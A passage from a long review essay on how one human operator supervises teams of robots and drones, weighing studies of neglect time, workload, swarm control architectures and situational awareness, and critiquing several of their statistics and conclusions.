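- approving every weapon launch;
- answering messages from a command centre.

To approve a plan, the operator compares the current schedule with the software's proposed one, and can drag in extra tasks to see whether the vehicles have the time and fuel for them. The operator approves the list of tasks but does not choose which vehicle does each one, and the vehicles can later swap tasks without the operator's approval. An operator can therefore do this job well without knowing where a particular drone is going, and may have no reason to look at that drone for a long time.

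The planner allows for uncertainty about where targets are, but assumes that the vehicles work as expected. If an engine began to fail, or a drone took longer over a task than planned, someone would have to deal with it.

### What operators added to the automated plan

Cummings and colleagues tested whether a human operator improves such a planner's results or makes them worse. Participants supervised four simulated vehicles (two unarmed drones, an armed drone and a boat) in three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. For comparison, one person acted as an operator who accepted every plan and never added a search task.

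Operators who worked with the planner but changed about 30 percent of its plans found more targets than the obedient operator at every prompting rate. The improvement was always more than 20 percent and reached 50 percent. They also covered up to 30 percent more of the area at the two faster rates, but not at the slowest.

The computing needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. It searched nearby areas efficiently but could miss a promising one on the far side of the map. An operator could compensate by spotting that area and adding it to the task list.

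People made no measurable difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed or to tracking, which requires fast, precise calculation and which the planner already did well. This favours having the operator set search goals rather than supervise routine tracking.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Only nine of the 31 participants followed the instruction to consider new plans when prompted, and Cummings and colleagues compared only those nine with the obedient operator. The other 22 performed worse, so an employer should expect less than the 50 percent improvement from an ordinary group of people using the same screen. The nine were busy for an average of 44 percent of the time, but this figure leaves out time spent monitoring. Ten minutes is also too short to show how an operator's attention changes over a whole shift.

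### When the software replans too often

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how participants who cooperated less with the software differed from the others. Frequent replanning could cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and got better results. Those with negative attitudes to drones tended to do worse.

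These are associations, since the experimenters controlled how often people were prompted but not whether they cooperated. Someone who found the display confusing might have ignored the prompts and also performed badly, without one causing the other. But the finding makes sense given how the planner works, because a person who keeps changing the task list makes the vehicles abandon plans they have just made.

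Even with the obedient operator, who never disagreed with the planner, the vehicles searched more of the area as the interval between plans grew from 30 to 120 seconds. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles searched only when they had time to spare. New tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next plan, which left more time for searching. Less frequent replanning is therefore not simply better, because it also delays other tasks.

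The operator's approval is the bottleneck. The planner could produce an improved schedule about every ten seconds, and the experimenters had to suppress most of these schedules to keep to the experiment's intervals. Speeding up the vehicles' negotiation could increase the operator's workload if the operator must still approve each result.

### Assigning tasks to the group

A study published in 2014 compared two ways of giving orders. In one, the operator assigned each task to a particular vehicle. In the other, the operator wrote a list of tasks and the vehicles divided it among themselves. Overall performance was significantly better with the task list, and it held up better when workload increased. Clare and Cummings had found, with a similar decentralised system, that doubling the number of tasks raised operators' workload by only about 50 percent.

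Some engineers conclude from results like these that one operator could control an almost unlimited number of vehicles, as long as the group produced a manageable number of tasks. This is true almost by definition, and the number of vehicles one operator can control depends on how the number of tasks grows with the group. If a person has to check the pictures from every drone, twice as many drones will produce about twice as many pictures to check, however they divide the flying.

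It is also doubtful that the benefit comes from decentralisation. A central computer could assign the tasks on the same list to the vehicles and spare the operator the same work. The comparison shows the value of letting software assign the tasks. An experiment on whether it helps to let the vehicles assign them among themselves would have to keep the operator's screen the same and change only where the assignment takes place.

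### A simulation of both architectures

*Should we get involved?* comes closer to this second comparison. It simulated teams of 4, 6, 8 and 10 robots under both centralised and decentralised control. The operator either had no involvement, helped with a task or took a robot away for another purpose. Each of the 24 resulting scenarios ran 40 times.

Overall, the architecture did not significantly affect how long requests took to complete (p = 0.796) or how many tasks failed (p = 0.222). Larger teams had fewer failures, but the difference between 8 and 10 robots was not significant.

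The two architectures were quite similar, which may explain the result. Both assigned tasks by the robots' chance of failure, and neither searched for the best overall combination of assignments. Suppose robot A has a 0.2 chance of failing at task 1 and 0.3 at task 2, robot B has a 0.3 chance at task 1 and 0.8 at task 2, and each can take only one task. A planner that starts with the lowest chance of failure gives task 1 to A and leaves B with task 2, so the expected number of failures is 1.0. An auction that begins with task 1 does the same. A planner that compared whole combinations would swap the tasks, reducing the expected number to 0.6. The simulated central planner started with the lowest chance of failure, so it did not make full use of its wider view of the team. The simulation also left out communication failures, which are one of the main reasons to decentralise.

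The effect of architecture varied with the combination of team size and human involvement (p = 0.001), but it is unclear which architecture was better for small teams. According to the paper's discussion, a central planner may allocate tasks better when there are few robots, because it has more information. However, centralised teams of four robots had more failures and longer completion times, according to the paper's design recommendations.

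The results on human help follow largely from the assumptions. The simulation calculates a robot's chance of failure as

chance of failure = (radiation dose + task difficulty) / 200

where the dose accumulates over the robot's working life. When the operator helps by steering the robot, the simulation divides the difficulty by three. A robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60 therefore has a 0.5 chance of failing alone and a 0.3 chance with help. Teams with help averaged 2.77 fewer failed tasks than teams without it, but some reduction was inevitable once the formula assumed that help makes tasks easier.

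In the scenarios called "human intervention", the operator takes a robot away to do something else, and its original task automatically fails. Teams in these scenarios averaged 9.11 more failures than teams left alone. The paper recommends avoiding human intervention where possible, but the simulation included only these interruptions, not cases where an operator notices a robot heading into trouble and rescues it.

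The operator in the simulation also never gets tired, loses track of a robot or keeps one waiting while helping another. *Should we get involved?* leaves the operator's cognitive load to future research. Its finding about architecture therefore concerns how well robots complete their tasks, not whether one person could supervise them.

### When leaving a swarm alone helps it

The neglect curve assumes that a robot's performance falls or at best stays level after the operator looks away. A swarm may behave differently, because its robots need time to respond to one another after each command. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term neglect benevolence for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it a new command.

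In their experiment, 21 people guided a simulated swarm of 40 robots around an open area to find coloured targets. The operator could send all the robots a direction to travel in. Each robot misjudged this direction by a random amount, so they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot adjusted its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. After enough rounds, robots that were still in contact moved in the same direction. Each new command reintroduced errors, so the robots had to align their headings again.

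An operator who corrected the swarm too soon could therefore break it up. This mattered because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time.

Walker and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, commands and pictures travelled instantly. In the second, each took 10 seconds, so the operator saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed each robot's predicted position.

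| Condition | Direction commands | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as support for neglect benevolence. But people with the delay and no prediction found significantly fewer targets than people with no delay, while those with the delay and the prediction did about as well as people with no delay. The experiment is good evidence that a swarm settles when its operator waits, but not that waiting improves the mission. The delay both made people wait and gave them out-of-date information, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. A further experiment could separate them by showing operators the swarm without delay and making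 them wait for different lengths of time between commands.

In a later experiment described by Kolling and colleagues, operators watched a swarm move into one formation and had to choose when to order a second. Giving the order as early as possible did not always get the swarm into the second formation soonest. Operators found it difficult to judge the best moment by watching the robots, and a display that used information from the control algorithm seemed to help.

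Neglect benevolence means that a long gap between contacts is sometimes good for the robots. The gap doesn't always free the operator to attend to other robots, because an operator waiting for a swarm to settle has to keep watching it unless the software can signal when it has settled.

### The case for keeping a central planner

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) argues for centralised control where failure could cost lives or damage critical infrastructure. A central planner can compare combinations of tasks across the whole team and send everyone a new plan when conditions change. It can also be built to always make the same decision given the same information, which makes it easier to test beforehand and to investigate afterwards. Having one clear authority also makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

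They claim in their abstract that centralised systems with backup command posts and communication links "outperform alternatives across all metrics", but their own comparison does not support this. They rate centralised control higher for efficiency, predictability, adaptability and human involvement, but decentralised control higher for fault tolerance and robustness of communication. They base these ratings on their reading of other studies and report no experiment.

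The argument about people matters more for the operator. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich write that an operator who has to switch between the whole swarm and single vehicles may lose situational awareness. They expect decentralised control to require such switching, because people would have to deal with individual vehicles. In the task-list experiments, however, the operator of a decentralised team dealt with tasks and left the details to the vehicles. This switching is a real problem, but it depends on how the operator gives orders, and either architecture can allow orders to the group.

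Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also consider it virtually impossible for a person to take an active part in the decisions of a decentralised swarm. This is probably right for 40 robots that average their headings, where there is no individual decision to approve, but it is too strong a claim for an auction. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, operators approved every task list and every weapon launch. They could do so because the system was a hybrid, in which a program at the ground station checked plans and presented them for approval, and the vehicles then divided the approved tasks. This system, although it had only four vehicles, is a counterexample to Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's low rating of hybrids for human involvement.

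The best argument for decentralisation is that the team can keep working when part of the system fails. Vehicles that carry their own planners can finish their tasks after losing contact with the ground, and can reassign work among themselves faster than if they waited for a central decision. Each extra vehicle also brings its own computer, whereas a central planner must handle more calculations and messages as the team grows. Europhysics News describes decentralised control as highly scalable in principle but complex to scale in practice, because the drones affect one another. Backup command posts protect a centralised team from the loss of one post, but not from a hill or a jammer that cuts the robots off from every post.

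For an inspection team inside one building with a reliable network, predictability may therefore matter more, and a central planner is a reasonable choice. Drones searching a valley with patchy radio coverage may have to carry on alone for the search to continue at all. When the link returns, a centralised team that stopped when it lost contact is roughly where the operator left it, but a decentralised team may have moved on, swapped tasks and begun new ones. The operator then has to work out what has changed before giving the team another order.

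## Whether fewer tasks mean less workload

The second premise is that an operator whose robots need help less often has less to do. "Less to do" could mean three things, which don't always change together: fewer tasks, such as sending a robot somewhere or freeing one that is stuck; a smaller share of the operator's time spent on tasks; or less workload, which depends on how hard the tasks are as well as how many there are.

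### Contacts per hour

In the running example, each contact with a robot takes 30 seconds and the original robots can run alone for 90 seconds. Each robot therefore needs the operator 30 times an hour, and four robots need 120 contacts, which fill the whole hour. If an engineer raises neglect time to 270 seconds, each robot needs 12 contacts an hour and the four need 48. These contacts take 24 minutes, or 40 percent of the operator's time.

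If the team stays at four robots, the operator gains 36 free minutes an hour. If the employer increases the team to ten, the operator is back to 120 contacts an hour and has no free time, but each robot is still left alone three times as long as before. The operator then faces any harm from the longer gaps without a lighter workload.

| Team | Time alone between contacts | Contacts per hour | Operator busy |
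|---|---|---|---|
| 4 original robots | 90 s | 120 | 100% |
| 4 improved robots | 270 s | 48 | 40% |
| 7 improved robots | 270 s | 84 | 70% |
| 10 improved robots | 270 s | 120 | 100% |
| 4 improved robots, 60 s per contact | 270 s | 44 | 73% |

In the last row, the operator needs an extra 30 seconds per contact to work out what happened during the longer gap. The number of contacts falls by almost two thirds, but the total time they take falls by only about a quarter.

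None of these figures includes time spent watching. Suppose the operator with four improved robots checks each one for nine seconds every minute. That takes 36 seconds a minute, exactly the 60 percent of the operator's time that the improvement freed. The operator would still appear idle for most of the hour in a log of commands.

### How researchers measure workload

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, has six questions covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, perceived success, effort, and frustration or stress. Researchers combine the answers into a score, usually from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more workload.

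People normally fill in the workload index after finishing a task, so one score may cover half an hour that included both a quiet spell and a crisis. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that this timing also makes the index unsuitable for adjusting a system while someone is using it.

Another method is to give people a side task, such as answering questions, and see how much capacity they have left for it. Researchers also use physical signs such as pupil size and heart rate. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light and interest, and heart rate rises with stress as well as work. Different measures can therefore give different results for the same person at the same moment.

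### Taking tasks away without adding robots

The simplest way to test whether fewer tasks mean less workload is to automate some of an operator's tasks and keep the number of vehicles the same. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) did this in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, with 30 people and a simulated convoy of the operator's own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. The operator had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change their route when a report or an obstacle required it, and watch camera feeds for armed people and vehicles.

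Each operator completed three missions, designed to last 25 to 40 minutes, with a different level of help in each. In one, they did everything themselves. In another, a software agent called RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart. At the highest level, RoboLeader also proposed route changes, which the operator could accept or alter.

| | No help | Help with spacing | Help with spacing and routes |
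|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score (NASA Task Load Index) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Mission time spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Mission time spent looking at the central front camera | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |

Help with spacing had the effect the premise predicts. People spent about half as much time looking at the map, looked at the main camera more and spotted more threats. They also reported less workload, even though they spent some of the freed time on another task.

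Help with routes also reduced reported workload, but operators divided their time between the map and the main camera almost exactly as before and did not spot more threats. Perhaps they still had to study the map to judge a proposed route, and saved only the effort of drawing it.

Other measures also suggest that the second reduction was smaller than the ratings imply. Pupils were slightly smaller at each higher level of help, but blink rate and the number of eye fixations hardly differed between the two levels with help. Wright and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the lower ratings at the highest level.

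The effect of the help also varied with people's spatial orientation, the ability to work out directions from an imagined viewpoint. Wright and colleagues divided participants into two groups of 15 by their scores on a test of this ability. Low scorers spotted more threats with each increase in help. High scorers spotted the most at the middle level of help, but only about as many as low scorers when RoboLeader also proposed routes.

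A similar difference appeared in the questions that tested situational awareness. Help did not significantly change the average score on these questions. But without help, the low scorers answered 57.4 percent correctly, compared with 84.0 percent for the high scorers. With help, the low scorers almost caught up.

Wright and colleagues think skilled operators may have disengaged at the highest level because the remaining work did not hold their attention. Their eye-tracking data only weakly support this. People who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention had smaller pupils as help increased, while other people's stayed about the same size, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The two spatial-ability groups also did not differ significantly in how often or how long they fixed their gaze. The drop in performance is a reason to test for disengagement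 directly, perhaps by introducing bad route proposals and seeing who notices them.

### When an automated task comes back as monitoring

Monitoring an automated task takes less effort when the machine's work is easy to check. An operator can judge a proposed route on a map in a few seconds. A robot driving itself through a cluttered room is harder to judge, because the operator has to work out where it is going and why it has slowed down, and decide whether to take over.

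In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the benefit of automation depends on how complex a job is. Twenty people, most with a technical background, played a caregiver visiting an older person remotely, using a telepresence robot (essentially a camera and screen on wheels) in a mock flat. At the low level of automation, they drove the robot with a mouse and it slowed down near obstacles. At the high level, they clicked on a map and the robot found its own way, but they could take over at any time.

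The simple job was to find the resident (played by a humanoid robot), exchange greetings and drive back to the charging area. The complex job was to check several things in the flat, such as whether the front door was closed, whether the kitchen tap was running and whether anything on the floor could trip someone. Everyone did both jobs at both levels and rated each attempt from 1 to 5.

| | Simple job, driving | Simple job, robot navigates | Complex job, driving | Complex job, robot navigates |
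|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.00 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| Frustration | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| Own success | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| People who completed every subtask, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

On the simple job, people found the self-navigating robot less frustrating and thought they had done better with it, but both results reversed on the complex job. The reduction in mental demand also almost vanished there, but this result is doubtful because the reported F statistic (1.589) is far too small for the reported p-value (0.009).

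Olatunji and colleagues conclude that the lower level of automation improved performance on the complex job. People's ratings of their own success support this, but the completion counts do not, as 10 people completed every subtask when driving the robot and 11 did with automatic navigation. The comparison is also less clear because the study counted anyone who did more than half of an automated trial by hand as having succeeded at the low level.

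How often people took over from the robot is a better clue to the extra frustration. Twelve of the 20 did so, nine of them during the complex job. Some could not tell what the robot was doing or worried that it would hit something. Others took over because it had got stuck or had stopped facing the wrong way. The complex job required people to look closely at particular objects, so after driving itself to the kitchen, for example, the robot still had to point its camera at the tap. Automatic navigation removed most of the steering, but people had to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct its position.

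Each person had only one robot, so they had nothing else to do while it drove. An operator with several robots might welcome the free time and mind the corrections less, or might find it harder to notice when one was needed.

### One commander and about 100 robots

Much larger teams are possible if the operator gives orders to groups of robots and software works out the details. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Its evidence comes from a field exercise in November 2021 at a mock town for military training at Fort Campbell. The exercise was part of OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

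A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and wheeled robots to survey buildings, find targets and deal with simulated explosives. A mission plan that the team had prepared beforehand could launch dozens of vehicles at once. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a particular building, and let software choose suitable vehicles nearby. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

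The commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated their overall workload on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 percent, were overloads, and none were underloads. IEEE Spectrum reported that controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

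The overloads clustered at difficult moments. On 16 November, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched. Vehicles often block one another after a mass launch, and a commander would normally give them time to clear the blockage on their own. This time the commander intervened early with manual orders. During the 35 minutes of the visit, 16 percent of the workload estimates showed an overload, compared with less than 5 percent during the rest of the shift. One later overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

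The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing as the commander tried to give orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. Within about half an hour, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. Simulated vehicles are easier to command than real ones because they cannot block one another. Even so, the number of vehicles was a poor guide to the commander's workload.

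The other commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles. The software could still assign them automatically, but in one session it might have picked real drones when only simulated ones were safe to launch, so he had to select vehicles individually to avoid endangering the safety crew.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 3 percent figure. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017, so a newly trained operator would probably find the job harder. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the communications software, so the commander gave the orders but did not run the whole swarm alone. The vehicles were also not all working at once. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones, while others were out of action or having their batteries changed.

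The measurements had gaps too. The eye tracker could not be worn with the headset, so Adams and colleagues filled in the commanders' visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. The estimates therefore could not show sudden visual overload, although the job was mainly visual. The estimates could also be too high, because stress apparently raised the figures for physical workload. At one point on the visitors' day, the sensor-based estimate of the commander's workload was 60.6, just over the limit, while the commander's own ratings put it at 39.

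The exercise is good evidence that experts with a support crew can command a very large team for an hour or more. It is weaker evidence that they have spare capacity when something goes wrong, because that was when the overloads happened. An employer choosing a team size should consider the workload in the worst few minutes of a shift as well as the average.

### How a change in team size affects workload

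The number of robots can change during a shift as some break down and others join. Hunt and colleagues examined whether the previous team size affects how hard the current one feels. In two online studies with 34 people in total, participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. In each clip, one drone disappeared, and the participant reported which of four colours it was and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

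The first study used groups of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. People tended to report more workload when a group had just shrunk to a given size than when it had stayed at that size. When it had just grown to that size, they tended to report the same workload or less. For example, people tended to report more workload with 10 drones after 12 than after 8. Hunt and colleagues call the effect of a shrinking group "workload residue" and the effect of a growing group "easing in".

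The second study used groups of 8 to 24 drones and larger changes in group size. Both effects still appeared when the group changed by four drones, though workload residue was weaker. Neither appeared with changes of eight or more. After these larger changes, accuracy fell if the group had grown and rose if it had shrunk. Several participants said that sudden large increases were stressful.

If workload residue is real, an operator may not feel the full relief immediately after a few robots are removed. But the effect could also come from how people use a rating scale. Someone who has just answered 5 may answer 4 when the task gets a little easier, even if they would have answered 3 without the earlier clip. The same habit would produce easing in, and a large change might be obvious enough to make people rethink their rating from scratch. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests,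 and seven-second clips are very different from a shift spent assigning tasks and dealing with faults.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps and using larger changes to "shock" operators out of workload residue. Adding robots gradually seems sensible and has little downside. A deliberate shock is harder to recommend because, if robots suddenly disappear, an operator may have to work out what happened to them.

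### Too little work and spare capacity

If engineers automate tasks and the employer adds no robots, the operator may have too little to do. Workload researchers commonly expect performance to suffer at both extremes. Operators with too much work cannot keep up, and those with too little may get bored and stop following what the robots are doing. Wright and colleagues add that people process information less actively when automation does more, so they have to catch up on the state of the system before they can start a new task. Having few tasks for an hour can therefore make the next hour's work harder.

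The studies here contain little direct evidence of this harm. The algorithm never classified the OFFSET commanders as underloaded, and the drop among skilled RoboLeader operators has other possible explanations. Hunt and colleagues cite research on drone control in which people did better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant, so an occasional quiet spell may do no harm.

Free time can also be useful, because an operator who isn't rushing between robots can help one before it gets into trouble. Whetten and colleagues studied this spare capacity in 48 people, who searched a simulated area for explosives either alone or in pairs. In the harder version of the task, they had six robots for finding bombs inside buildings and eight for clearing mines outside. As a side task, a simulated commander asked them questions every 12 or 13 seconds.

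In this version, sharing the robots gave people spare capacity. People in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. They answered 42 percent more of the commander's questions and reported 36 percent less mental activity and 27 percent less time pressure.

Although pairs were more relaxed and answered questions better, they found only slightly more mines than people working alone, an average of 30.5 between them compared with 28. Whetten and colleagues think this is because most of the mines were near building entrances, and once the operators had cleared these, the rest were scattered and hard to find.

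Whetten and colleagues used a computer simulation to see what spare capacity could achieve in a task that did not run out in this way. In the simulation, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. A fully loaded operator returns to each robot only when its performance has reached the minimum, but an operator with free time can return sooner and keep performance higher. Total performance was highest when the operator had 50 percent free time, which meant supervising five robots instead of the maximum of ten. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for communication between the two.

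The exact figure of 50 percent depends on the model. With the settings that Whetten and colleagues chose, a robot that gets only the minimum attention never rises above a tenth of its maximum performance, so extra attention can help a great deal. The model also leaves out operator errors and the time it takes to switch between robots. It illustrates why a maximum team size may not be the best team size, but an employer cannot use it to decide how many robots to assign.

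Queues are another reason to leave the operator some free time. For the four improved robots in the example, the simple queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds, which rises to 70 seconds with seven robots. With ten, the operator has no free time and the wait grows without limit. Even if these figures are too high for such small teams, the last few robots add far more delay than the first few.

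## What happens to situational awareness when robots are left alone for longer

The third premise is that longer neglect time weakens the operator's situational awareness. Whether it does depends on what the operator is supposed to be aware of. An operator who last looked at a robot four minutes ago knows less about its position than one who is steering it, but could have spent those four minutes on the other robots or on the mission as a whole.

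### One robot, the team and the mission

Endsley's three levels of awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) can apply to a single robot, to the team or to the mission. Suppose six robots are searching an office building after an earthquake:

| | One robot | The team | The mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Robot 3 has stopped in a corridor | Two of the six robots have stopped | Nobody has searched the east wing |
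| Understanding | A cable has caught its wheels | Both stopped where the ceiling had collapsed | Most of the staff worked in the east wing |
| Anticipating | Its battery will run out before anyone can free it | The next robot to go that way will get stuck too | The search will not finish before dark |

An operator can have good situational awareness of one robot and poor awareness of another. Someone who has spent five minutes steering robot 3 off a cable knows a lot about robot 3 but may not have noticed that robot 5 has stopped.

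Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran into this conflict in *FleetScape* while designing a mixed-reality headset display that shows a fleet of inspection drones over a miniature 3D model of the buildings. In an early version, the model automatically centred on the drone the pilot had selected, then turned, zoomed and followed it. This let pilots take control of the drone faster, but they said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The final version zooms in more gently.

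Longer neglect time could therefore reduce awareness of each robot while leaving awareness of the mission unchanged, or even improving it. An operator who frees stuck robots mostly needs the kind of awareness in the first column of the table, while one who decides where to search mostly needs the kind in the last column.

### How researchers measure awareness

The most common objective test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the work, hides the screen and asks questions with checkable answers, such as which robots have stopped and why. This measures what the operator knows at that moment, but the interruption makes it impractical for very short tasks. Because the screen is hidden, an operator who doesn't remember a robot's battery level also gets no credit for being able to look it up in a second.

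Another approach is to ask people how aware they felt. The usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which people fill in after a task. It has ten items in three groups: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. Researchers combine the totals as

awareness rating = understanding − (demand − supply)

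This formula causes a problem for anyone testing the third premise. Suppose an operator's answers add up to 15 for understanding, 16 for supply and 18 for demand, which gives a rating of 13. An engineer then makes the robots more autonomous, and demand drops to 9. The rating rises to 22, although the operator understands the situation no better.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites two other reasons for caution. In ratings by licensed control-room operators, demand and supply scores varied with answers to the workload index's questions about mental demand, time pressure and effort, while understanding scores varied separately. A direct comparison of the two awareness tests found that the freeze test measured accurate knowledge, while the self-rating was more closely related to confidence.

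Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, for instance from how quickly a person notices a fault. This doesn't interrupt the work, but people can know what is going on and still perform badly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of pilots in a new fighter aircraft. Freeze tests showed that the pilots' awareness had improved, but their missions went no better, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

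Wattearachchi and colleagues used all three kinds of measure in one experiment. Thirty-one people used a tablet to help a swarm of 20 simulated robots reach a target and to mark dangerous areas that the robots could not detect. Each task lasted five minutes, with two pauses for 14 questions each. The researchers measured performance by how close the centre of the group of working robots came to the target.

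In the second round of tasks, people who scored higher on the freeze tests tended to get their robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and remaining distance. People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant relationship with distance. Wattearachchi and colleagues say that the test scores and self-ratings agreed, but they report a correlation of −0.51 between them. If the minus sign is correct, people who scored higher on the tests tended to rate their awareness lower.

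These results favour freeze tests over self-ratings. They don't prove that awareness improved performance, since people who are good at this kind of task may do well on both the questions and the guiding. In the version of the task with moving dangers, performance also changed between the first and second rounds while overall scores on both awareness measures stayed about the same. The median distance from the target grew from 2.4 to 9.5 metres.

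### Why awareness might fall

The simplest reason situational awareness falls is that the operator looks at the robot less often. A robot moving at half a metre a second can be 45 metres from where the operator last saw it after 90 seconds, and 135 metres away after 270. A screen that always shows the robot's position removes most of this problem, but only if the operator looks at it. The operator may also have missed events that are no longer visible, such as the robot failing to open a locked door.

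An operator who has just sent a robot to the loading bay knows where it is going and why without looking at a screen. If the robot chose the loading bay itself, the operator has to read both off a display or guess them from the robot's movements.

Endsley and Kiris tested something close to this in 1995, in an experiment without robots. People made decisions in a navigation task with an expert system whose role ranged from none to making the decisions itself. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation were slower to decide after the failure than those who had decided for themselves all along. Freeze tests showed that they perceived the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decisions, did less harm.

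Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. Their participants had not left the system to do something else. If they were right, an operator could lose understanding of a robot that makes its own decisions even while watching it constantly, and looking more often would not fully restore that understanding.

Operators also need time to rebuild awareness when they return to a robot, and this time is part of Crandall and colleagues' switch cost. Rebuilding is quick if the robot has been driving down an empty corridor. It takes longer if the robot has changed its plan twice, and longer still if the operator has to rebuild awareness of several robots in a row.

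### Automated path planning

Lewis and Sycara review a series of experiments with robot teams that tested several of these ideas. The experimenters inferred awareness mainly from how accurately people marked victims on the map, since an accurate mark depends on knowing where the robot is and which way it is facing. They did not use freeze tests.

The first experiment had three groups of 15 people. One group steered the robots, watched the video and marked victims. Another only explored. The third only searched the video while the robots moved by themselves, though participants could turn the cameras and pause a robot to mark a victim. Everyone worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

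The robots in the search-only group replayed routes from the group that only explored. A path planner would have made the comparison unfair, because it would have kept the robots moving continuously and probably covered more ground. Routes from the group that both explored and searched would also have been unfair, because the robots would have paused wherever an earlier operator had found a victim.

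People who only searched found more victims, reported less workload and placed their marks significantly more accurately than people who did the whole job. Both groups became less accurate as the number of robots increased.

The second experiment used a real path planner. Sixty pairs of people each controlled 24 robots, either steering them or letting the planner do it. The robots covered about as much ground either way, but again, pairs who used the planner found more victims and marked them more accurately.

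So far, these results are the opposite of what the third premise predicts. The timing data are more mixed. With the path planner, operators marked victims sooner after they appeared on a camera feed than with manual steering. But once operators had selected the robot, they took longer to place the mark.

Lewis and Sycara suggest that people who steered had to study the map to set waypoints, so when they selected a robot, they already knew where it was and which way it faced. People with the path planner spent more time watching the row of small camera feeds. They spotted victims sooner, but then had to work out the robot's position. On this account, automation shifted awareness from the robots to the scenes in front of them more than it reduced awareness overall.

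Lewis and Sycara point out that operators with less work may instead have had more attention to spare for careful marking. This could also explain the slower marks, since careful marking takes longer. Freeze tests in which operators had to say where each robot was could have distinguished between these explanations.

This kind of delay after selecting a robot lengthens interaction time and so lowers fan-out. Here, however, earlier detection more than offset the delay, so the total time between a victim appearing and being marked still fell.

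### Automated image collection

In the other kind of automation that Lewis and Sycara review, operators still steered the robots but saw the site differently. At the end of each series of waypoints, the robot took a panorama, a set of pictures stitched into one wide view, and stored it at that point on the map. Operators could search the panoramas when they had time, instead of watching live video from several robots at once. The designers hoped operators would search more thoroughly with less mental effort.

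In the first comparison, people had four robots and either live video or panoramas. Those with live video placed significantly more marks within 2 metres and within 1.5 metres of a victim. Lewis and Sycara take this as a sign that people using panoramas marked less accurately and therefore had less awareness. But poor accuracy should matter most at the strictest standards, and the differences were not significant at 1 metre or 0.75 metres. People with panoramas may just have found fewer victims.

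A follow-up with 4, 8 and 12 robots gives clearer evidence. This time the two groups placed similar numbers of marks within 2 metres of a victim, but people with panoramas placed substantially fewer within 1.5 metres. They found about as many victims but marked their positions slightly less accurately.

| Automated task | Victims found | Accuracy of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, with recorded routes | More | Better |
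| Path planning | More | Better |
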